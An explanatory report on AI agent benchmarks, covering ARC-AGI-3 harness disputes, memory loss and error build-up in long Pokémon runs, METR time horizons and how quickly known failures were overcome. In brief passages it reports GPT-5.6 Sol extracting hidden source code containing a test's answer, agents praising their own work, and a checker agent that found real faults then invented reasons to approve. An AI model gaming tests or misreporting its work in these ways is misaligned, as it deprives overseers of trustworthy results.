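Later models described the games more abstractly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 described objects and systems where Opus 4.7 had described pictures. Opus 4.8 got through early levels but still committed to a wrong intermediate goal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

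GPT-6 Astra went further and invented a compact notation for each game. One half-line note gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and the fact that the player is carrying nothing. Another lists which parts of a mechanism to lengthen or shorten, in order. Such notes preserve the rule as well as the position, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do when it carried its mistake about clicking into the next level. The notes show how the models' play changed, but they don't show which change in training caused this.

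ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could solve the games. Leading models now tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

### Two harnesses for the same model

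In the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same simple interface. The model's replies carry over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes, but its private reasoning doesn't. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of July also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 40 screens, and some levels take more moves than that.

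OpenAI's engineers changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. They kept its private reasoning from one action to the next and compacted old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it isn't clear which change mattered more.

The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use features of this kind from its developer. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning in a form outsiders can't read and compacts long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra on the hidden games in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

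| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost, rounded | Provider Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

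In the Standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned, but in the Provider Adapter it hardly did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to "none" in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Every adapter run also cost less than every Standard run, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

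So Astra could solve nearly all of these games, and most of its failures in the Standard harness came from losing its earlier work. This is good evidence for the memory explanation, because the model and the games were the same in both cases.

The lost work may have consisted more of the history than of private reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. This setting may also have led the model to think in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. That would explain why "none" did better than "low" under that harness, but this is a guess. Runs that changed one feature at a time would be a better test.

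But memory can't account for the whole rise since July. GPT-5.6 Sol had both features in OpenAI's test and still reached only 38.3%, on easier games. In the Standard harness, which gave neither model those features, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Astra must have been better at working out the games, at choosing what to write down, or both. Choosing what to write down had been a problem in Pokémon too.

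### The dispute over 99.9%

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test could no longer measure improvement. News reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW later explained that the two scores came from different harnesses. ARC Prize compares models using the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games with that harness.

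OpenAI argues that it trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and that its products let them do so. A test that deletes the reasoning after each action therefore measures the model under conditions in which people seldom use it. Deleting the reasoning also makes the comparison with human players odd, because they remember why they made their last move.

François Chollet accepted part of this in July, after OpenAI published its results for Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his view that harnesses made for the benchmark are off limits, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make scores less comparable, but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Standard harness may not have been entirely fair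 either. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the interface.

The 99.9% score is better for comparing Astra with people, because they also keep their memories while they play. The 62.7% score is better for comparing it with Sol or any other model tested in the Standard harness. Neither score accounts for cost. The 99.9% run averaged about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus the bonus for success.

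ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree less about Astra's ability than their argument over the figures suggests. In a statement that OpenAI published, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested. ARC Prize also says that Astra meets the standard set by the games, but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize considers the real world more complex and open-ended.

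It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games still were to Astra. The hidden games are not on the web, but *ARC-AGI-3* had warned in March that a company could train a model on many similar games, as ARC Prize believes happened with the earlier puzzles. If Astra was trained this way, its high score partly reflects that preparation. A new set of games with a different kind of screen and different controls would help to settle this.

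Other companies soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. It gives one score per model and omits the harness used. For Astra's generation, that score is the Provider Adapter result, so the newer scores may not be comparable with 62.7%.

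Most of the smaller models on the list still do very badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on the games. If the harnesses were comparable, a model's skill at finding rules from solved examples is a poor guide to whether it can find them by playing.

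## Memory and error build-up in long runs

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness kept its earlier work, but no harness can keep everything from a game as long as Pokémon. Claude Opus 4.6 took about 30,000 steps to reach the last cave in Pokémon Red. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a run in which each step added about 1,000 tokens. At that rate, 30,000 steps would add up to 30 million tokens, thirty times what a one-million-token context window can hold.

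Developers usually trim the history long before the window is full. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the history again at every step. Over the 1,000 steps it would take to fill a one-million-token window, the model would read about 500 million tokens. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has stored from an earlier request, but rereading that much text is still expensive.

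### What a harness throws away

The simplest method is to drop the oldest text, as the first Vending-Bench did. The agent keeps an exact record of recent events and loses everything before them, important or not. Compaction keeps a summary of the older history, but the model has to choose what to include before it knows what it will need. When Hu's harness discarded old screenshots, for example, the model lost anything it had seen but not described.

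Repeated compaction loses more information than compacting once. Gemini's harness for Pokémon Blue compressed its existing summaries again every 1,000 turns, according to *Gemini 2.5*. If a minor fact has a 90% chance of surviving each compression, its chance of surviving ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Facts in regular use probably survive more often, because the model is more likely to keep repeating them.

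A note in a file doesn't go through this repeated rewriting, but the model has to write it, look it up at the right moment and not delete it while tidying up. Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, had written a lateness policy and still needed a reminder that it existed.

Anthropic has also used context resets, in which the harness clears the window and a fresh copy of the model starts from a handover document. The company introduced them for long programming jobs because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it estimated that its window was nearly full. Compaction didn't stop this "context anxiety", because the same agent continued with a shortened history. The behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic dropped the resets. A reset uses extra tokens and time, and the new copy lacks any details of the earlier work that the handover document leaves out.

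### One mistake that lasted 1,800 turns

A false note can do more damage than a missing one. In one of Hu's early runs, a small model on a local computer wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It acted on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu had to abandon the run.

The arrow keys do nothing, and after a few attempts the model concludes that no direction works. Hu thinks a wall or menu that the model hasn't noticed is a much more likely cause than a frozen game. The harness then shows the model its conclusion beside every new screenshot, so the model has little reason to try walking again and never gets the evidence that would correct it. When the harness next compacts the history, it removes the failed button presses but keeps the conclusion, and the model can no longer check how few attempts it made.

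Hu responded by adding an instruction that the model should treat its notes as past guesses and, if they describe the game as stuck, read the screen again and take one concrete action. Claude Fable 5 later played under this rule without getting caught in a similar trap, but it was a far stronger model, so its run is weak evidence that the rule works.

Google calls the same problem "context poisoning", and *Gemini 2.5* reports that the false beliefs in Gemini's summaries and goals could take a very long time to undo. Some led Gemini to let its whole team faint to get back to a Pokémon Center, which costs half the player's money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done the same at Mt. Moon because of its false belief about Route 4.

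Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, reproduced this persistence in a much simpler task. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, received 400 short records one at a time and had to number its answers. It answered without reasoning first and made no counting errors in 8,000 undisturbed steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's earlier answers by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the false number, although the jump was visible in its history. In another 20 runs, the harness supplied the correct number before each message, and the model returned to the right count within two steps every time.

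Counting is an extreme case, since each answer depends almost entirely on the last one, but errors can also persist in ordinary office work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes data analyses in which an agent leaves out a filter or picks the wrong column early on. The agent then bases every later step on the faulty table, so the final report can be consistent but wrong. When something looks odd, agents often patch the latest step instead of revisiting the assumption behind it.

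Serval's reminder worked because it came from outside the model and was always right. In Pokémon, the screen can serve the same purpose, but only if the model reads it correctly and trusts it over its own notes.

### What two Claude models wrote down

Later models take better notes. Anthropic compared the files two models had written after about 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. It recorded what characters told it whether or not the information mattered, and two of its files covered nearly the same facts about two caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders and had won three badges. One file listed lessons from its failures, such as how to beat a Pokémon that puts opponents to sleep and how the destination in a maze of arrow tiles depends on where the player enters.

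The comparison doesn't show how much the notes contributed to the badges, because Opus 4.6 also saw and planned better, and a player who gets further has more useful things to write down. Well-organised notes can also be wrong. One of Opus 4.6's notes described a wall as "CONFIRMED SOLID" along 20 squares. If correct, the note saved the model from testing the wall again, but the wording would also have discouraged it from looking for a gap it had missed.

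Anthropic's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, suggest that summaries have improved too. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its compaction budget, whereas Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84% in the same setup. A bigger budget should let an agent search for longer without losing track of what it has found. Sonnet's flat score suggests that its summaries left out information it needed, though it may instead have run out of useful searches to try.

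Sonnet 4.5 could still benefit from keeping notes. On a related test, BrowseComp-Plus, giving it a folder for notes raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%.

Fable 5 seems to have continued the trend. Anthropic had it play Slay the Spire, a card game in which players start over when they lose, so lessons from one attempt can help in the next. Lasting notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the scores or the number of games, so the improvement from notes could still be small. If notes added two points to Opus 4.8's score, for example, they would have added only six to Fable 5's.

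All these figures come from the company that sells the models, and most of them compare models that differ in many ways. The two results for Sonnet 4.5 are easier to interpret because the model stayed the same.

### Accuracy falls before the window is full

A model can also fail to use information that is still in its context window. Each of Serval's records carried a four-character code, and Qwen3-8B had to report when a code had appeared before. The history never filled more than about 60% of the window, but errors about repeated codes became roughly nine times as frequent after step 200 on one computer and twelve times as frequent on another.

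Late in the run, the model still recognised codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier about as well as before. But on the first computer it missed a quarter of the codes from 150 steps earlier and a tenth of those from 300 steps earlier. It also reported new codes as repeats 39 times after step 200, compared with once before. If memories only faded with distance, the codes from 300 steps earlier should have been the hardest to recognise, although each miss rate is based on only 80 cases. The false alarms suggest that the model confused the codes with one another as they accumulated.

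Irrelevant text also causes errors. When Serval inserted a block of it before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, though it added up the numbers in each record about as accurately as before. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model recognise repeats, but also made it lose count in every run. A harness that repeats the map, the goals and the notes at every step may therefore help with one part of the task and harm another.

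The effect also occurs in larger models and without irrelevant text. Du and colleagues (2025), cited by Serval, found that length alone lowers accuracy, even when the added text is blank space. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp when it read everything its searches returned, and 61.6% when it could write programs to filter the results first. Filtering also left room for more searches, which may explain some of the gain.

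This problem differs from ordinary forgetting because a larger context window doesn't solve it and may make it worse, as seemed to happen to GPT-4o mini in the first Vending-Bench.

### The arithmetic of small errors

Even if nothing is lost from the context window and accuracy stays constant, small errors add up. If a model has a chance *p* of getting each step right, it has a chance *p*ⁿ of completing *n* steps without an error. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37%.

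*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*. The answer is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% chance, a model with 99% accuracy per step can manage 69 steps, while one with 99.9% accuracy can manage 693. The two models would score almost the same on a test with one step per question. The illusion in the title is that progress seems to be slowing down when measured on short tests, even though it can still make much longer tasks possible.

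The formula assumes that a single error ruins the task. If the model notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the chance of success becomes (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)ⁿ. With 99% accuracy over 100 steps, repairing half the errors raises the chance from 37% to about 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to about 90%. Repairs take extra steps, so in Pokémon, where a player can undo most mistakes, errors tend to make a run longer instead of ending it. The exceptions are errors the model never notices, such as the false note about movement.

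Models have not been very good at finding their own errors without outside help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a 2025 comparison of three models. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of the questions correctly and then repaired 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but repaired only 16.7% of its errors, probably because the few questions it got wrong were the hardest ones. If neither model changed any correct answers to wrong ones, GPT-3.5 would still have been wrong on about 25% of the questions after checking, and the strongest model on about 5%. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the errors that current systems make may also be on the hardest questions.

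Outside checks work better than an agent's review of its own work. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work, so it gave the checking to a separate agent that opened the finished program in a browser and clicked through it. In a comparison with one run per setup, Opus 4.5 built software for making video games. Working alone, it produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. A team with a planner and a checker produced a playable game, but cost more than 20 times as much. The checker also needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it would find real faults and then produce reasons to approve the work anyway. It had an advantage over Gemini's critic in Pokémon because it gathered fresh evidence, while the critic read the same context as the player, including any false beliefs.

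### When a model reads its own mistakes

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and the list stays in the context window throughout. On every turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

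The team tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All except the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. That implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn, so accuracy fell after the first turn.

Longer input could explain the decline, but so could the errors already in the history. To separate the two, Sinha's team replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With no errors in the history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which must be due to the length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The team calls this self-conditioning and attributes it to language models learning to produce likely continuations, since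 a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

Larger models overcame only one of the two problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because their training rewards correct results, or because the harness removed their earlier reasoning, leaving less for them to imitate.

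The team counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A reasoning model can therefore score 100% on these turns while carrying a wrong total to the end. Reasoning stopped old mistakes from causing new ones, but the experiment didn't require the model to correct the old ones. That would explain how o3, also a reasoning model, could keep acting on a misread position in Pokémon for hundreds of steps.

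Sinha's team also measured how many additions leading models could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table applies the formula, assuming a constant error rate.

| Model | Additions in one reply | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

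Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at keeping a running total, yet it finished Pokémon Blue in 2025, while Sonnet 4 never finished Pokémon Red. Gemini's harness tracked the map and the character's position, so Gemini didn't have to remember them from step to step, as it had to with the total. A wrong turn in a cave also wastes only a few steps, whereas one wrong addition makes the final sum wrong.

It is less clear how often self-conditioning occurs in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which step was wrong in such tasks is subjective.

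### Forgetting and error build-up need opposite remedies

Keeping more of the history should help an agent that has lost a fact, but keeping less should help if it is repeating its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues confirmed the second prediction by showing the model only its most recent turns, which let it continue for longer before failing. They could drop the earlier turns because the task requires only the latest total and the next word, but an agent that forgot the beginning of a Pokémon game would lose its map and its goals.

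When asked to recheck the whole sum on every turn, some models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new errors while checking.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept more of its history. How useful an agent's history is depends on how accurate it is. A strong model that mostly understands a game leaves a reliable record, and deleting that record forces the model to repeat work. A weak model's record may contain so many errors that a shorter one is better. The best harness for one model can therefore hold back the next, as happened with Anthropic's resets.

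An experimenter can test for forgetting by adding the missing facts by hand. To test for error build-up, the experimenter can restart the run from the same point with the false statements removed and nothing added. If the agent recovers only in this second version, its own errors were misleading it.

### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

The best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and the time they take defines each task's length. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures to estimate its chance of success at each task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which that estimated chance is 50% and 80%.

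The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long an agent can run. An agent often finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

A model's 50% time horizon is much longer than its 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate is a fairly weak standard of reliability, yet GPT-5 meets it only on tasks of less than half an hour, even though it "can do two-hour tasks" by the usual headline figure. For Claude Opus 4.6, the first published figures were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but a cut of that size would still leave Opus 4.6's 50% horizon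 roughly ten times as long as its 80% horizon.

If chance errors accumulated at a steady rate, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would be smaller. If each minute of human work counts as one step in the formula, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. GPT-5's 80% horizon would then be 44 minutes instead of 25. The model fails more often on short tasks than the formula predicts, and its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

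METR's own data suggest why. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors were purely random, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. So for many tasks, the outcome depended on whether GPT-5 could do that kind of work. The 50% horizon therefore reflects both how reliable a model is and how many kinds of task it can do at all.

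OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the same slow decline in the company's own research work. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the formula, doubling the length squares the chance of success, which would give 21% for the longer tasks. Success rates varied more by kind of work than by length, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

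These tasks are messier than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that computer-scored tests favour clear-cut problems, and that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work is much shorter than METR's trend implies and is growing more slowly. METR similarly says that its tasks, unlike most jobs, come with complete instructions and automatic scoring.

The measurements have also become less certain as models have improved. By May 2026 METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable, because its tasks were too easy. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

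*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Work that depends on judgement also gives an agent less chance to repair its errors, because a badly chosen research question can look reasonable for weeks, whereas a faulty program usually fails a test within minutes.

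## How quickly the failures were overcome

By late 2026, AI models had overcome most of these failures. The table shows how many months each one lasted after it became widely known. A failure counts as overcome once some model finished the task or did about as well as an average person.

| Failure | Widely known | First overcome | Months | What overcame it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the Rs in "strawberry" | around the start of 2024 | by November 2025 | up to about 24 | Better models, perhaps trained on the question |
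| Finishing Pokémon in a strong harness | February 2025 | May 2025 | 3 | A stronger harness and another company's model |
| Finishing Pokémon in Claude's harness | February 2025 | May 2026 | 15 | Better models and some changes to the harness |
| Finishing Pokémon from screenshots alone | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 | A better model, according to Anthropic |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | February 2026 | 11 | A harness that combined several models |
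| The office shop's losses | June 2025 | December 2025 | 6 | Better models, tools and procedures |
| Reading clocks | 2025 | not by April 2026 | open | Best score about 50%, against 89.1% for people |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | July 2026, nearly | 6 | Better models that could run Python |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | 6 | A better model, helped by a harness that kept its earlier work |
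| Illegal moves in chess | no clear date | partly, by December 2025 | open | Longer reasoning, with a list of legal moves on request |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as overcoming the failure. Land's harness scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which is above the human average by test grid (66%) but below the average by puzzle (75%). People who followed the Pokémon streams say that Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in about March 2026 in a harness comparable to Claude's, although Gemini could also write its own route-finding programs. Counting that run would shorten the 15 months to 13. The shop is the least certain entry, because Anthropic reported the improvement itself, and journalists had talked the newer agents into giving away their stock only weeks earlier.

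On the harder hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra beat the 48% average that OpenAI estimated for human testers. It did so in both harnesses, so the case is clearer than it may seem from the argument over the two scores.

### Did later failures close faster?

The two failures from 2026 each lasted about six months, while the failure on ARC-AGI-2 lasted 11 months and those on the harder versions of Pokémon lasted 15 or 16. Part of this apparent acceleration comes from the table ending in December 2026. A failure that became known in March 2026 can't have lasted 15 months by then, so failures from 2026 can appear as overcome only if they were overcome quickly.

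The standard for success also matters at least as much as the year. The failure at Pokémon took either three months or 16 to overcome, depending on how much the harness helped the model.

The three ARC sets allow a fairer comparison, because Chollet and his colleagues built each new one to resist the methods that had worked on the previous one. The first set lasted about five years, until o3 overcame it in late 2024. The second lasted 11 months and the third about six. Progress on this kind of test has sped up, though more effort may explain part of it, since companies now compete on these scores. OpenAI, for example, announced its ARC-AGI-3 result on the day it launched Astra.

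### Small gains and a finish line

*On getting unstuck* describes how steady gains, rather than a breakthrough, led to Claude's win at Pokémon. But finishing a game is all or nothing, so small gains can produce a sudden success. If a game has ten hard obstacles, a model that gets past each one 80% of the time will finish about 11% of its runs. If it improves to 95% per obstacle, it will finish about 60%.

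The scoring rule has a similar effect in ARC-AGI-3, where halving the number of actions quadruples the score for a level. The rule can't explain the whole rise, because the early models left most levels unfinished.

Higher spending doesn't explain the jump to 30.2% in July either. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5's run cost $20,700, while GPT-5.6 Sol's cost $25,100 and scored about a quarter as high. The gap on ARC-AGI-2 closed more gradually, in several steps between late 2025 and September 2026.

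### The strawberry question

Models that answer the strawberry question correctly can still fail on slightly different questions, so the disappearance of a failure within months doesn't show that it never mattered.

For a long time, even the largest models wrongly answered that the letter R occurs twice in "strawberry". Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, blame the way models receive text. GPT-4 receives the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and the same word in capitals as four different ones. The tokens don't show their letters, so the model has to learn the spelling of each from its training data.

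By November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the original question correctly, but small variations still caused mistakes. Gemini, for example, failed when Rabe and colleagues misspelled the word with an extra R and added a parenthesis. They found their examples within a few attempts but didn't measure how common such errors are. They also suspect that companies trained recent models on the question itself, but their evidence, two screenshots from January 2026, is too little to settle the matter.

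A model that answers one letter-counting question correctly may still fail at most others. In the study's main experiment, researchers trained two small models on the same text and gave one of them extra information about how each token is spelled. That model found three Rs in "strawberry", while the ordinary one found two. But on 2,450 questions about counting letters in various words, the model with spelling information was right only 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other, and neither could spell a word backwards.

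*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on similar tasks. Asked for the number of characters in a string, the smallest Qwen3.5 model was right 69.8% of the time and the largest 95.8%, so progress on spelling may not all come from training on a famous question. But words split into many tokens remained difficult. Without reasoning first, the models were correct on 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but only 46.2% of those split into six or more. Random strings of letters were easier than English words of the same length, because the software splits them into shorter tokens.

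In the hardest task, models had to extract the characters between two given positions in a text of several hundred words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. The task is hard for people too, since it can require counting to the 1,500th character. But the result does show that good performance on short strings doesn't carry over to long ones, at least for models of this size.

### Chess with a list of legal moves

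In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Before every move, a model could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. It forfeited the game if it failed three times in a row to give a valid reply, or used ten turns without making a move. Even with the board and legal moves available, models without extended reasoning forfeited 71.9% of their games on average, and reasoning models forfeited 24.4%. Only o3, at its medium setting, won all 30 games.

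The failure became famous because models struggled to work out which moves were legal, and a model that picks from a list doesn't need to do that. So o3's perfect record shows success only on the easier version of the task. Later models play better. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* puts two Gemini 3 models at the top of a chess ranking, well above the previous generation, but the ranking doesn't show how often a model breaks the rules.

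Writing a chess move in the correct notation is a separate skill from choosing a legal one, and most models have it. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), GPT-5 with moderate reasoning gave a malformed move in 0.07% of its answers, but Claude Opus did so in 14.4%. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, July 2026) reported that leading models still make illegal moves because they lose track of the pieces. Claude wrote the summary in that post, so it is weak evidence.

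### Pokémon without a walkthrough

After repeating the start of Anthropic's FireRed run, Hu tested Claude Fable 5 in the same harness on a game its training data almost certainly didn't cover. *The Brave Wanderer* (Hu, 2026) describes 2,000 turns of Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game from January 2026 in which the player joins the villains.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
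| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |

The model learned the menus, won battles and caught Pokémon, but it kept getting lost. At turn 456 it walked past a building that it described as looking like a Pokémon Center. More than a thousand turns later it received an errand to that building, and near the end of the run it was still guessing at the building's location.

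Hu concludes that the bottleneck is turning pictures into a map, not memory. But the lost building suggests that memory mattered too, since the model had failed to write down what it saw. Hu also acknowledges that the new game opens with a much harder maze than FireRed does, so the missing walkthrough can't fully explain the slower progress. A cleaner test would rearrange the map of FireRed itself, which Hu planned to do next.

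The result fits earlier tests that used other fan-made Pokémon games and ARC puzzles written in punctuation marks. In each case the model kept some of its skill, but it was less skilled than its score on the familiar version suggested.

Hu wondered whether Anthropic had trained Fable 5 on Pokémon, because the company had so publicly associated itself with the game. The model can recall FireRed in fine detail, while a small model on Hu's computer mixed up the starting Pokémon of different games. But larger models recall more about most subjects. Hu proposes quizzing models from several companies on the same obscure facts about FireRed. If they all do equally well, the knowledge probably came from public text.

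Such a quiz would detect extra knowledge about Pokémon, but not practice at playing from screenshots. *Training VLMs to use vision-only inputs to play games* reports that a small open model had already been trained to do this before Fable 5's win. So a company could do it, though nobody has shown that Anthropic did.

If a failure was overcome quickly, that is good evidence that it was not a permanent limit of language models. It is much weaker evidence that the underlying weakness has gone, because a company may have trained on the famous example or a harness may have worked around it. A failure can also do harm before it is overcome, as when the newsroom's vending machine ran up a debt of more than $1,000 in 2025.

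### What forecasters expected

Early forecasts of when Claude would finish its first Pokémon game were far too optimistic. *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened in March 2025 on Metaculus, a site that collects predictions. When only five people had taken part, their median answer was July 13, 2025, and they gave a 4.9% chance to a date after the end of the year. Claude finished ten months after the median date. By the time eight people had taken part, the estimate had moved past December 31.

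One participant accepted part of the blame, because his regular reports on Claude's progress had encouraged the others. He said forecasts for 2026 were much better and since February had mostly been for May or June. They were also easier to make, because Claude had by then reached the last cave before the final battles.

The harness made forecasts about other models harder to judge. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the creator of *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* had to decide whether Gemini's win counted. They considered Gemini's second run borderline, then ruled that Gemini had done enough of the work itself and settled the market as a yes, though a stricter judge could have decided the opposite on the same facts. In an early version of another market, *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, five traders put the chance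 at 44%. That market also settled as a yes, in June 2025.

In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked ten forecasts its blogger had made in January and found that milestones had arrived 30% to 50% faster than predicted. One forecast gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year a model would play Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without more help than Claude's harness gave. The blogger counts this as met in June, when Fable 5 finished FireRed in about 50 hours. That verdict is generous, since the average person finishes Pokémon Red in 26 hours by Bradshaw's figures. The blogger defends it by arguing that a child's brain does far more computation in that time.

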